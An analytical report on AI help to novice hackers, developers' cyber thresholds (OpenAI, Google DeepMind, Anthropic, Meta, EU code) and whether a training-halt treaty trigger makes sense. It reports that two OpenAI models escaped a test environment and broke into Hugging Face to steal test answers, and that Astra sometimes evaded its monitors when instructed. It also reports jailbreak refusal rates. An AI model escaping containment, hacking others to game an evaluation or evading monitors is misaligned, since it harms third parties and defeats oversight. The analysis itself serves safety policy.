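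| Romance and similar scams | 23,159 | 626 | $19 million |
| Data breaches at organisations | 3,963 | 60 | $4.3 million |
| Malware | 893 | 42 | $1.2 million |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | 16 | $0 |

Investment scams account for 71% of the money lost. The table is a poor guide to where criminals use AI, because victims can report only what they notice. Someone who lost savings after watching a fake celebrity video may well realise that AI made it, but a company whose files are locked has no way of knowing whether a chatbot helped write the ransomware. The 16 ransomware complaints are therefore not evidence that ransomware gangs rarely use AI. The figures by type add up to only about 13,500, so some 8,900 complaints are missing from the breakdown.

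The count can also be too high. The FBI marks any complaint that refers to AI, so a fraud selling shares in an imaginary AI company would count even if the fraudster didn't use AI. The FBI first marked complaints this way in 2025, so there is no earlier figure to compare with.

These losses are also weak evidence about novices. The FBI says that organised criminal businesses in Southeast Asia run most cryptocurrency investment scams, the costliest type of fraud, using trafficked people as forced labour. Many of those workers may be unskilled, but the people directing them are not beginners.

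Voice fraud has been growing too. ZeroFox found that weekly attempts over Microsoft Teams were nearly ten times as high in mid-2026 as in mid-2025. Coveware, a company that handles ransom cases, warns law firms in *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) that gangs are phoning senior partners and tricking them into giving up data from their own laptops, without any sophisticated hacking. AI can write the script for such a call or clone a voice, but the calls can also be made without it, and neither company separates those that used AI from those that didn't.

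### Explaining a 20% rise

AI's contribution to the number of recorded attacks is hard to isolate. If a country recorded 1,000 ransomware attacks one year and 1,200 the next, the rise could come from a change in how many organisations there are to attack, what share of them gangs attack, what share of attacks the victims notice, or what share of those they report.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
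| Organisations that gangs could attack | 100,000 | 104,000 | +4% |
| Share attacked | 2.5% | 2.62% | +5% |
| Share of attacks that victims notice | 80% | 84% | +5% |
| Share of noticed attacks that victims report | 50% | 52.5% | +5% |
| Attacks recorded | 1,000 | 1,200 | +20% |

Together, these small changes produce the whole 20% rise. The true number of attacks rose from 2,500 to about 2,720, or 9%, and nearly half of that increase is because more organisations went online. Attackers' use of AI can explain only the rise in the share of organisations attacked, which accounts for roughly 50 of the 200 extra records. Those 50 could also have other causes, such as cheaper access to networks or a gang that regrouped after arrests.

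AI can also have a large effect without changing the total number of victims. If AI lets attackers try twice as often, while better defences halve the share of attempts that succeed, the total stays the same. A flat victim count therefore doesn't prove that novices have gained nothing.

To isolate AI's effect, researchers need two groups of potential victims that undergo the same changes in reporting and detection, only one of which is exposed to AI attacks. Suppose a new AI attack tool works against some kinds of system but not others, and each group had 500 recorded attacks in the first year. In the second year, recorded attacks rise to 573 in the group the tool doesn't work against and to 627 in the other. Without the tool, the exposed group would probably have had 573 attacks too, so the tool is responsible for about 54. Researchers don't need to know how much reporting improved, as long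 as it improved equally for both groups.

This comparison could mislead, because attackers who pick up the tool may abandon other targets, which would lower the 573 and make the tool look more harmful than it is. The tool's users would also include experts, so investigators would have to judge each attacker's skill from the evidence left behind, as Amazon did with the firewall attacks. The comparison may still be possible with ARTEX, because the FBI says its abuse began in August 2026. The data would have to come from companies that investigate break-ins, since leak sites don't record what tools an attacker used.

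### What official bodies conclude

In January 2024, the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years (*The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*). In British intelligence assessments, "almost certainly" means a probability of about 95% or more. The NCSC also judged that AI was making it easier for novice criminals, hackers-for-hire and hacktivists to get into systems and gather information.

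In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, the NCSC again expected attacks to become more frequent and intense. But it considered fully automated, advanced attacks unlikely before 2027 and thought skilled people would still have to take part.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in their operations. It leaves open whether AI has increased the overall scale and severity of attacks, because cause and effect are hard to establish.

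These positions are compatible, because the NCSC was forecasting, with access to secret intelligence, while the international report covered what researchers had already demonstrated. The NCSC's forecast is hard to check, because attacks increased over the two-year forecast period, as predicted, but might have done so without AI.

The NCSC and the FBI differ more sharply over how far novices can get. The NCSC's 2024 judgement covered getting in and collecting information, and in 2025 it still expected advanced attacks to need skilled people. But in November 2026 the FBI warned that minimal expertise is enough with ARTEX. By then, the FBI had seen 18 more months of model improvement and a tool in use. Google's report that month of attacks that ran without a person is also some evidence against the NCSC's expectation. However, those attacks used flaws that software makers had already fixed,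 and the NCSC's doubt was about advanced attacks.

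## What AI developers did when cyber thresholds were crossed

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the highest cyber threshold in the company's safety policy. OpenAI had promised to halt development at that level until it had worked out adequate safeguards. It released Astra two days later, after judging that the safeguards were ready.

The threshold concerned what Astra could do by itself, so its effect on novices played no formal part in the decision. Other large developers have mostly written their thresholds in a similar way, focusing on untrained people for biological weapons and on automated or high-impact attacks for hacking.

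### Who the thresholds are about

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three dangers. A model is High for biology if it meaningfully helps a "novice", defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, create a known biological or chemical threat. A model is High for cyber if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The cyber definition does not depend on who is using the model.

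A model reaches Critical for cyber if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". A model with this second ability would help novices greatly if its safeguards failed, since anyone can state a goal. But novices can do damage with much weaker models, because many organisations are not hardened targets, including the victims of the firewall attacks.

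*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls the High threshold vague and objects to its emphasis on automation, because AI might massively boost human attackers before it automates anything. That objection is probably stronger for experts than for novices, since RAND's results suggest that novices gain mainly when an agent does the work. If so, a threshold for automated attacks on badly defended targets would be a fair substitute for one that mentions novices, but OpenAI's threshold is for better-defended targets.

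A cyber threshold for novices could also use a fixed baseline, as the biology threshold does. The biology threshold compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, whereas the baseline for marginal uplift moves with each release.

Under the first version of Google DeepMind's safety framework, from May 2024, a model would reach a critical cyber threshold if it enabled an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as disrupting national infrastructure. The company replaced that wording in 2025, and by September a model would reach the threshold if it helped with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale, whoever the attacker was. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest handling.

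Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) added lower "tracked" levels for significant risks that appear before the critical ones. These cover weapons, and AI research and misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions), but not cyber. A tracked level for hacking would have been a natural place to include the help AI gives novices. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the new levels but criticises the company's continued reliance on its internal judgement.

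Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, starts from outcomes it considers catastrophic, such as an automated break-in to a corporate network that follows best security practice, or widespread economic damage from large-scale scams. The scams could involve novices, but Meta's test is whether the model would make the catastrophe possible.

Anthropic, by contrast, had no formal cyber threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy before 2026. Until then, the policy listed hacking among the abilities the company would keep investigating. None of the attacks Anthropic has described, by novices or anyone else, could therefore have crossed a cyber threshold in that policy.

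### The European wording comes closest

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the code and a California law, closely follows the code's description of cyber risk as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". Lower barriers to entry help novices, so this is the closest any of the main texts comes to naming novice uplift in hacking.

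Developers still have to decide how much AI can lower the barrier to hacking before it crosses a threshold. OpenAI sorts cyber ability into three tiers. Help with known methods of attack belongs in the lowest tier, even if it assists a campaign against several organisations. The middle tier requires substantial uplift to "small organizations", and the top tier uses the same definition as Critical. Much of the help that went to the firewall attacker Amazon reported would probably fit in the lowest tier.

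The harm must also be very large. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In 2025, victims reported a total of roughly $20 billion in losses to the FBI's complaint centre. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a much lower minimum of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Reaching $1 billion would still take 2,000 ransoms of $500,000 each. But one attack can cause that much damage in other ways, and the attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost an estimated sum well above $1 billion.

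| Text | Who carries out the attack | Severity of harm | What it can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone, with much of the work automated | Thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars | Release |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model, from a general goal | The same | Development and release |
| Google DeepMind | Anyone the model helps | Severe, with no figure | External release |
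| Meta (2025) | Mostly the model | Catastrophic | Release, or development in the worst cases |
| EU code | Anyone, including people who face lower barriers | Large-scale attacks | Development and release |
| Anthropic (before 2026) | No formal cyber threshold | None set | Nothing specific to cyber |

Google DeepMind states that it requires protections against misuse before external release, but not for internal use or further development. It does require security to prevent theft of the model's files. The EU code also covers development, because developers who sign it agree to proceed only if they find the risks acceptable, though each developer judges its own model.

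### A precaution in February

Before any model reached the High threshold, OpenAI said in a cyber resilience plan that it would act as though each new model could reach it. It described a High model as one that can break into well-defended systems through unknown flaws, or that meaningfully assists complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites.

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as High for cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold but could not rule it out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less careful, calling it the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026).

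Acting without proof was fairly easy for OpenAI, because its High threshold requires safeguards but does not stop development. The company could restrict some uses, monitor accounts and still sell the model. A company that had to stop all training as soon as it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold would have a much stronger reason to dispute the evidence. Thresholds with mild consequences are therefore easier to apply early than thresholds that trigger a halt.

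Even the mild consequences led to a dispute. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment protections its policy requires for models rated High. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said the group had misread the policy but admitted that the policy's wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI held that these protections are necessary only if a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without direction.

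The Midas Project has a reasonable case based on the policy's text. The policy requires protections against misalignment for any large-scale internal use of a High model. It mentions long-range autonomy in its description of the risk, not in the list of requirements. OpenAI can reply that the protections exist to address that risk, but it both wrote the rule and decided which reading was right.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

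In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable unreleased model. According to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, several specialists thought the models had already reached the Critical threshold, in which case OpenAI should have halted development.

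Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said the model appeared to meet the definition. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, agreed on a plain reading but noted that the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels". The flaws used in the break-in may not have included the most severe kind, such as those that give an attacker deep control of an operating system.

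OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold, but it promised a technical report. In August it said that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High and that Astra had played no part in the break-in. It did not say separately how it had classified the unreleased model.

A precise definition can still leave it unclear whether a real event meets it. The models had found an unknown flaw, used it and attacked another company without anyone directing them, which is very close to what the threshold was meant to catch. But the threshold requires "many" hardened systems and "all severity levels", which a single incident can hardly satisfy. A halt tied to tests of general ability may therefore not be triggered by the kind of incident most likely to alarm the public.

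### What OpenAI paused

After the break-in, OpenAI first stopped running its most advanced models in any research work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes tighter isolation of research systems and constant monitoring. The monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

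Astra's test results led to further restrictions. On 7 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. On 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many other Astra projects were waiting to move to more secure systems. Smaller training runs continued.

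OpenAI lifted its most important pause on 28 August by restarting the large run, four days before it formally classified Astra as Critical. Its 1 September announcement, *Path to Astra* (2026), says some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

OpenAI links the two-week pause to the break-in, and the stricter rules for Astra to the possibility that Astra was Critical. The embarrassing break-in therefore seems to have slowed training at least as much as the threshold did. The two causes are hard to separate because OpenAI was dealing with both at once, and each made the other more urgent.

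### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

The *Preparedness Framework* commits OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". Read literally, this ends the halt once OpenAI has written adequate standards, but elsewhere in the framework OpenAI also commits to having safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development.

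Whether OpenAI kept to this depends on when the obligation began. If it began on 7 August, when the company could no longer rule out Critical capability, the smaller training runs that continued afterwards are hard to reconcile with a complete halt, unless the new controls already counted as meeting the standard. If it began on 1 September, OpenAI already had its safeguards in place and had nothing to halt.

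OpenAI chose the date on which it classified the model. If a company waits until its safeguards are ready to announce that a model has crossed a threshold, a halt that lasts until they are ready takes no time. This isn't necessarily bad faith, since the policy tells staff to start work on safeguards as soon as a model seems likely to cross a threshold. A careful company should prepare early, and doing so makes the halt shorter or unnecessary.

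In the same policy, OpenAI also said in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI classified Astra using the 2025 definitions. It had published new security measures by then, but *Path to Astra* does not mention a finished rewrite.

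The beta version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, first published in December 2023, let the company continue developing a model only if it scored "high" or below, rather than "critical", after protections were applied. The newer rule doesn't require a model's score to fall to a set level, so the decision rests more on OpenAI's judgement of its safeguards. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

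### Astra's release

The evidence that Astra was Critical came from automated tests and from experts who tried it on difficult targets. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the score may be too high. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw that it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a newer test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

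In the expert tests, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. These results are much stronger evidence than the score of 100%, and they match the threshold's wording fairly closely. They are weak evidence about novices, because specialists ran the tests and OpenAI tested Astra without the restrictions that ordinary users face.

OpenAI relied on those restrictions to justify the release. On its tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison somewhat overstates Astra's improvement, because OpenAI designed such tests to beat its earlier models. A 91.5% refusal rate is also not enough by itself. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, a person who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also uses automated filters,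 account monitoring and bans, so the real chance should be much lower.

OpenAI also gave the public a version of Astra that was weaker at hacking. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI expected its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work by mistake. It gave a small group of testers access to the advanced cyber abilities first, and planned to extend access to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. This protects against novices as long as they can't get a vetted defender's account, but one of the forum sellers in ReliaQuest's review claimed to offer one.

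OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, also discloses that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra sometimes succeeded when testers instructed it to evade OpenAI's monitors. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that a lack of failures in its tests does not prove that Astra is reliable in other settings. OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable, and its policy did not require anyone outside the company to agree.

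By the end of September, OpenAI had added "dots", a set of always-on agents that run on Astra, to the system card. Crossing the highest threshold had delayed some work and made it more expensive, but did not stop OpenAI from releasing the model or building products on it. The policy did not require OpenAI to stop once the company judged its safeguards sufficient.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

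Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development of models it could not make safe enough. It removed that promise in version 3 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one careful developer stopped while others continued with weaker protections. This is a serious argument, because the less careful companies would then have the most capable models and the most influence over how people use them. But it also counts against any promise to stop alone, however dangerous the model.

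Critics worried about losing a clear point at which to stop. Chris Painter of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told *TIME* magazine that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. Novice hacking seems to have followed that pattern, since no one model release marked when novices became dangerous.

The other developers have similar exceptions. OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections, but it must say so publicly, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully increase, and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind considers whether other public models are similarly capable and have few protections, since its own release would then add little risk. OpenAI's exception is the strictest, but all of them make a company's restraint depend on what its least careful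 competitor does.

These exceptions matter more when anyone can download a strong open-weight model with few safeguards. Each company can then argue that restricting its own equivalent model protects nobody. The exceptions are reasonable for deciding whether to release a model, but they make company policies a weak basis for a halt. An agreement among governments could remove this excuse by binding competitors too.

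### What international proposals would forbid

The best-known international red lines for AI do not mention novice hackers. Chinese and Western scientists proposed them in March 2024 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing. Under the cyber red line, no AI system should be able to carry out attacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. Under the weapons red line, no system should substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. The scientists thus addressed AI helping people design weapons, but for hacking they addressed only attacks that AI carries out by itself, much as OpenAI did a year later.

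The Beijing threshold of "serious financial losses" is far lower than OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars. An agent that robbed one large company without human help could arguably cross the Beijing line. The attacks Google reported in November, which ran without a person, come closer to that line than anything known about novices, but the coverage doesn't describe serious financial losses.

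The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft agreement in November 2025 that would ban training runs above a fixed amount of computation. The ban would apply whether or not dangerous abilities had appeared, so evidence about novice hackers could neither trigger nor delay it.

The Beijing statement, the institute's draft and the conditional treaty from Scholefield and colleagues contain no specific condition about novice uplift in hacking. Anyone who wants to tie a halt to novice uplift would have to write that condition, including which novices, which targets and how much harm.

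## Whether a condition already met can still trigger a training halt

By some definitions, novices already have the uplift that would trigger a training halt, which makes such a halt awkward to draft. The first three steps of the four-step argument against this trigger are largely right: novices have help, it comes from released models, and a halt cannot take those models back. The trigger would still be worth having if a halt stopped the help from growing, which depends mostly on which developers have to stop and how the condition defines uplift.

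### Does the condition already hold?

AI has almost certainly helped some novices with some attacks. The ransomware seller who seemed unable to program is a likely example. The claim that AI now lets novices in general carry out serious attacks is much stronger, and the best evidence for it is a RAND test in which no novice took part. If a treaty's trigger were "any help at all", the help some novices have already had would be enough to set it off. A stricter trigger would require showing that novices in general can carry out serious attacks, which nobody has done.

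A LessWrong post, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, argues that developers should pause a system "when it looks potentially dangerous, not definitely dangerous", so nobody would have to settle how much novices gain. That rule is sensible where a single mistake could kill thousands of people. But novice hacking does most of its harm through many separate attacks, and governments can watch the damage and respond as it grows. Waiting for better evidence is therefore less dangerous than it would be with biological weapons. The exception is the release of an open-weight model, because nobody can undo it once the evidence arrives.

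### Novices mostly use older models

The claim that novices get their help from released models is close to true by definition, since they can hardly use unreleased ones. It is more useful to ask which released models they use. None of the hacking cases in Anthropic's September publication involved the company's strongest models, and attackers who ran ARTEX mostly chose a cheap family of DeepSeek models.

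Opponents of a halt can reasonably argue that if novices do their damage with models well below the best, stopping work on the best ones won't affect the tools novices use. Novices probably haven't got everything they can out of those tools either. ARTEX made models already on sale more useful to attackers, and somebody could build a better version next year without any new model.

Supporters of a halt can reply that the models novices use now were recently close to the best. If open-weight models stay only months behind closed ones, today's strongest closed models are a rough guide to what anyone will be able to download within a year or so.

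The same fact may also favour safeguards over both positions, if the protections on Anthropic's strongest models explain the lack of cases. The use of older models is a strong argument against a halt meant to stop today's hacking, but a very weak one against a halt meant to limit what novices will have next year.

### What novices would hold a year after a halt

A halt can be judged by comparing the models novices could use a year after it with those they could have used without it. Suppose, for illustration, that on the day of the halt the best closed model can complete hacking tasks that take a human expert 10 hours. AISI estimates that the length of task models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, and that the best open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones. On the day of the halt, a novice could then download a model that completes tasks of between 10 / 2^(7/4.7)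 = 3.6 hours and 10 / 2^(4/4.7) = 5.5 hours.

| What happens during the year | Best open-weight model at the end, compared with the best closed model on the day of the halt | Tasks it can complete |
|---|---|---|
| No halt | 5–8 months ahead | 21–33 hours |
| Everyone stops, and no developer may improve on its own best model | 4–7 months behind | 3.6–5.5 hours |
| Everyone stops, but developers who are behind may catch up | Level | 10 hours |
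| Only closed developers stop, and open ones keep their pace | 5–8 months ahead | 21–33 hours |
| Only closed developers stop, and open ones slow to half pace once they catch up | 2.5–4 months ahead | 14–18 hours |

If a halt binds everyone, the best model a novice can download handles tasks of at most 10 hours, instead of the 21 to 33 hours it would have reached without the halt. A ban on training "stronger models" also has to specify what they are stronger than, because otherwise novices would still get the gains from 4 to 7 months of catching up.

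A halt that binds only closed developers may do nothing for this problem. If open developers keep their pace, novices will be as capable at the end of the year as they would have been without a halt. Defenders would be worse off. Those who can use the best closed models are now 4 to 7 months ahead of attackers who rely on open ones. If closed developers stopped, open models would catch up within 4 to 7 months, and after that anyone could download the most capable hacking models in the world.

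Open developers might slow down, because some train their models on the answers of other companies' models and could be left without a leader to copy. But customers and investors would have reason to move to the companies that were still improving. The half-pace row in the table is only a guess at how these effects might balance.

The treaty that Existential Risk Observatory proposes should include at least the United States and China. That is the minimum for addressing novice hacking, because Chinese companies have recently released the strongest open-weight models for hacking.

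The example leaves out several things. The true lag may be nearly double AISI's estimate. If it is 8 to 14 months, then a year after a closed-only halt, open models would be somewhere between two months behind the frozen closed models and four months ahead of them. Novices with stolen accounts could use the best closed models from the first day, at least where they could get past the safeguards. People could also keep improving the software around existing models and retrain open-weight ones on small budgets. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) points out that dangerous abilities do not necessarily require large training runs. So the figures for a halt that binds everyone are a minimum for what novices would have.

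### When states sign a condition that is already true

The strongest argument that the trigger is useless is that a government can't use it to decide which model to stop. If developers planned two models, one harmless and one able to shut down a power grid for anyone who asks, the condition "AI gives novices real help with cyberattacks" would be true before either existed and would stay true whichever one they trained. States that sign must either halt that day or find a reason to ignore the agreement, and a state willing to halt that day doesn't need a condition.

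Most thinking about such triggers assumes that the danger lies ahead. When the Carnegie Endowment set out the idea in 2024, it judged that the best models probably could not yet help many more people use catastrophic weapons. Karnofsky looks for abilities that might emerge relatively soon. There is also a political reason to set triggers in the future. In the LessWrong discussion of *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, one participant would ideally pause now but thinks a future red line is easier to accept than one for today.

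A condition that has already been met could still govern how a halt ends. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the conditions for halting development in company policies. A treaty could copy these, so that training stops now and resumes once protections are ready. But if training could resume only when novices no longer get help from AI, the states would have unintentionally agreed to a permanent halt, because the open-weight models that help novices will still be in circulation. An achievable condition for resuming would have to concern the next model's safeguards or how well likely victims can defend themselves.

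The opposite response is that a crossed line is the best reason to stop. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that people should now do whatever they would have promised if they had written their commitments several years ago. Since nobody knows which protections are appropriate, developers should pause at least until safety researchers agree on them and the developers have put them in place. The post's example is AI that seems to deceive people, but the same reasoning applies to AI that helps novice hackers. If a limit stopped applying once somebody crossed it, a developer could escape any limit by crossing it before negotiators agreed on it.

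*Smokey this is not Nam or already over the red line*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, describes a recurring pattern in which a new ability arrives, developers release it, and people then argue over whether it fits the definition. The discussion below the post includes an old joke about reservoir managers who respond to low water by moving the warning sign down and calling it "restructuring the baseline". Google DeepMind's removal of amateurs from its cyber threshold in 2025 somewhat resembles this.

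Participants in the same discussion disagree about what to do next. One side argues that each red line that is drawn and then ignored weakens later ones, so drawing more without political force behind them is at best unhelpful. A participant whose own list of red lines the post had cited replies that the existence of murder does not make criminal law unnecessary, and that past failures are a reason to define lines better and enforce them. Both agree that enforcement is missing. If they are right, a treaty that states sign and then disregard could do lasting damage, so a condition already met on the day of signing is a risky choice.

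Halting training because a line has already been crossed is also harder to justify in the case of novices. No major actor ever promised to halt when AI began to help novice hackers, so continuing breaks no promise. People can also now judge whether the fears behind a line were justified. Someone writing in 2020 might have set the line at AI that writes convincing phishing emails for anyone who asks, fearing a collapse of trust in email. AI has long since crossed that line, and the damage has been real but far short of a collapse. A rule that ignored this evidence would require a halt based on a mistaken forecast.

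A person who wants a halt now would probably do better to seek one without a condition. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, takes this approach. It sets limits on AI development and treats anyone who exceeds them without permission as trying to build superintelligence.

### Training halts and release rules

Many people who worry about novice hacking think a training halt is the wrong response to it. Novices do harm with models they can access, so the natural controls are safeguards, account checks and decisions about what to release. After their trial with chatbots, Aguirre and colleagues advised AI companies to keep developing advanced cyber abilities while preventing their models from enabling new attackers. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, crossing a capability threshold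 leads to extra scrutiny or stronger safeguards.

There are good reasons to treat hacking this way. Defenders also use AI, so a halt would deny them better models too. Software makers can also fix a flaw far more cheaply than governments can build new physical defences against a pathogen. Raman and colleagues therefore suggest that it may be right to draw a firm line earlier for weapons of mass destruction and to take a more adaptive approach to cyber. Karnofsky similarly reasons that early incidents of fraud might push banks to invest in detection, which would cut losses before they became catastrophic.

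This argument works best for victims like banks, which have money and security staff. A small clinic with an old firewall gets no protection from a defence that exists but nobody has installed.

Release rules also need to cover open-weight models, where they would affect novices most. In the timing example, a ban on publishing the files of stronger models would leave a novice with the same downloadable models as the strictest halt would, able to handle tasks of 3.6 to 5.5 hours, while closed developers went on training. The ban seems to give nearly the same protection with much less sacrifice. It would need agreement from the same countries as a halt.

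Unlike such a ban, a training halt also caps the closed models that novices reach through stolen accounts and jailbreaks, and it prevents the creation of model files that somebody could steal. It may also be easier to check, because someone can publish a finished model in an afternoon from anywhere, while a large training run needs a great many chips in a data centre. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists ways for governments to monitor this activity, including satellite images of chip factories and monitoring devices built into the chips.

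These advantages are real, but if novice hacking is the only concern, it is hard to justify stopping all AI progress for them. The case for a halt is much stronger when the same models pose other dangers. Scholefield and colleagues start from the possibility that advanced AI leads to human extinction, and their treaty covers malfunction as well as misuse. Novice hacking could support that case as evidence of how quickly dangerous abilities spread.

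### Three ways to write the condition

If negotiators still want a trigger based on novices, its wording decides whether it already holds. They could choose any uplift, marginal uplift above a set amount, or uplift that enables a stated level of damage. For illustration, let the set amount be 20 percentage points in the share of novices who complete an attack. Let the level of damage be $1 billion in a single incident, which is one of the minimums in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. RAND's two results then give different answers:

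| Wording | Trial of novices with 2025 chatbots | Retest with a 2026 AI agent | Does the condition hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any uplift | Yes on the best estimate, no if the gain must be statistically significant | Almost certainly | Yes |
| Marginal uplift above 20 points | No on the best estimate, possibly on the upper estimate | Yes compared with the 2025 chatbots, unknown compared with the models just before it | Depends on the comparison |
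| Uplift that enables $1 billion of damage | Not tested | Not tested | Not shown |

The four-step argument against the wording "any uplift" is right. The 18-point gain in RAND's trial was not statistically significant, but after seeing the retest, few people would sign a treaty whose force depended on that technicality. The wording is also too broad. Raman and colleagues warn against thresholds so low that they cover "anything detectable by any means available". A trial with 10,000 novices in each group could detect a gain of about 1.4 points, which would hardly matter to victims. A trial with 30 in each group would miss most gains, so the wording would give developers a reason to run small, careless tests.

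The marginal wording is hard to apply because RAND's trial compared chatbots with no AI, so it measured total uplift. If each new model added something, its marginal uplift would have been no larger than that total. Even if the marginal figure were 18 points, whether it met the threshold would depend on how much uncertainty the treaty allows. Raman and colleagues suggest that developers decide in advance whether the best estimate or the upper end of the plausible range has to stay below the threshold. The best estimate of 18 is below 20, but with 40 novices in each group, the upper end would be about 40. When the range overlaps a threshold, they recommend a larger study before drawing a conclusion.

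The gain in the retest seems well above 20 points, and on the harder chains it could be close to 100 if novices can run the agent as well as the researchers did. But Sperisen and colleagues compared 2026 agents with people using 2025 chatbots. A marginal test would compare Opus 4.6 with the best agent available the day before its release. No one has published that comparison for novices, so the marginal gain could be 5 points or 50.

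Only the damage wording clearly describes something RAND has not already found. RAND's challenges contained nothing valuable and had no defenders, so neither result shows that a novice could cause a billion dollars of damage. This wording can distinguish a harmless next model from a dangerous one, and it is closest to the losses of $10 billion or more that Karnofsky had in mind.

A halt triggered by the damage from a single incident could miss the harm novices do, because they mostly do it in small amounts. If 10,000 novices each caused $100,000 of damage in a year, the total would be $1 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold. A trigger based on total damage would catch this. However, it would depend on how many people choose to attack, which no laboratory test can measure. It would also require separating AI's share of the losses from everything else that makes them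 rise.

Testers also have to check for the ability before the damage happens. Karnofsky proposes basing triggers on "limit evals", the hardest tests of an ability that somebody could run in practice. For a trigger about state hackers, he suggests asking cyber experts to attempt difficult attacks on organisations that have agreed to it. A version for novices could give 20 people with no hacking experience an AI agent, 60 hours, and a full copy of a hospital group's network with a working security team. The condition would be met if three or more took control of the network and nobody in a comparison group did. Raman and colleagues recommend setting such thresholds some way short of the severe harm itself, so taking control of part of the network might be enough.

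An independent party would have to run the test. In a survey of AI experts that Raman and colleagues cite, 51% to 78% wanted third parties to set thresholds of this kind, and almost 97% thought an immediate halt was technically feasible once a developer crossed one. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* proposes an even simpler trigger for a different danger, AI that improves itself. Development would halt once models could complete, half of the time, tasks that take a skilled person two months. That number would leave developers less room to argue about definitions afterwards, but the hospital test is much closer to what novices could do.

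### How the baseline creeps upwards

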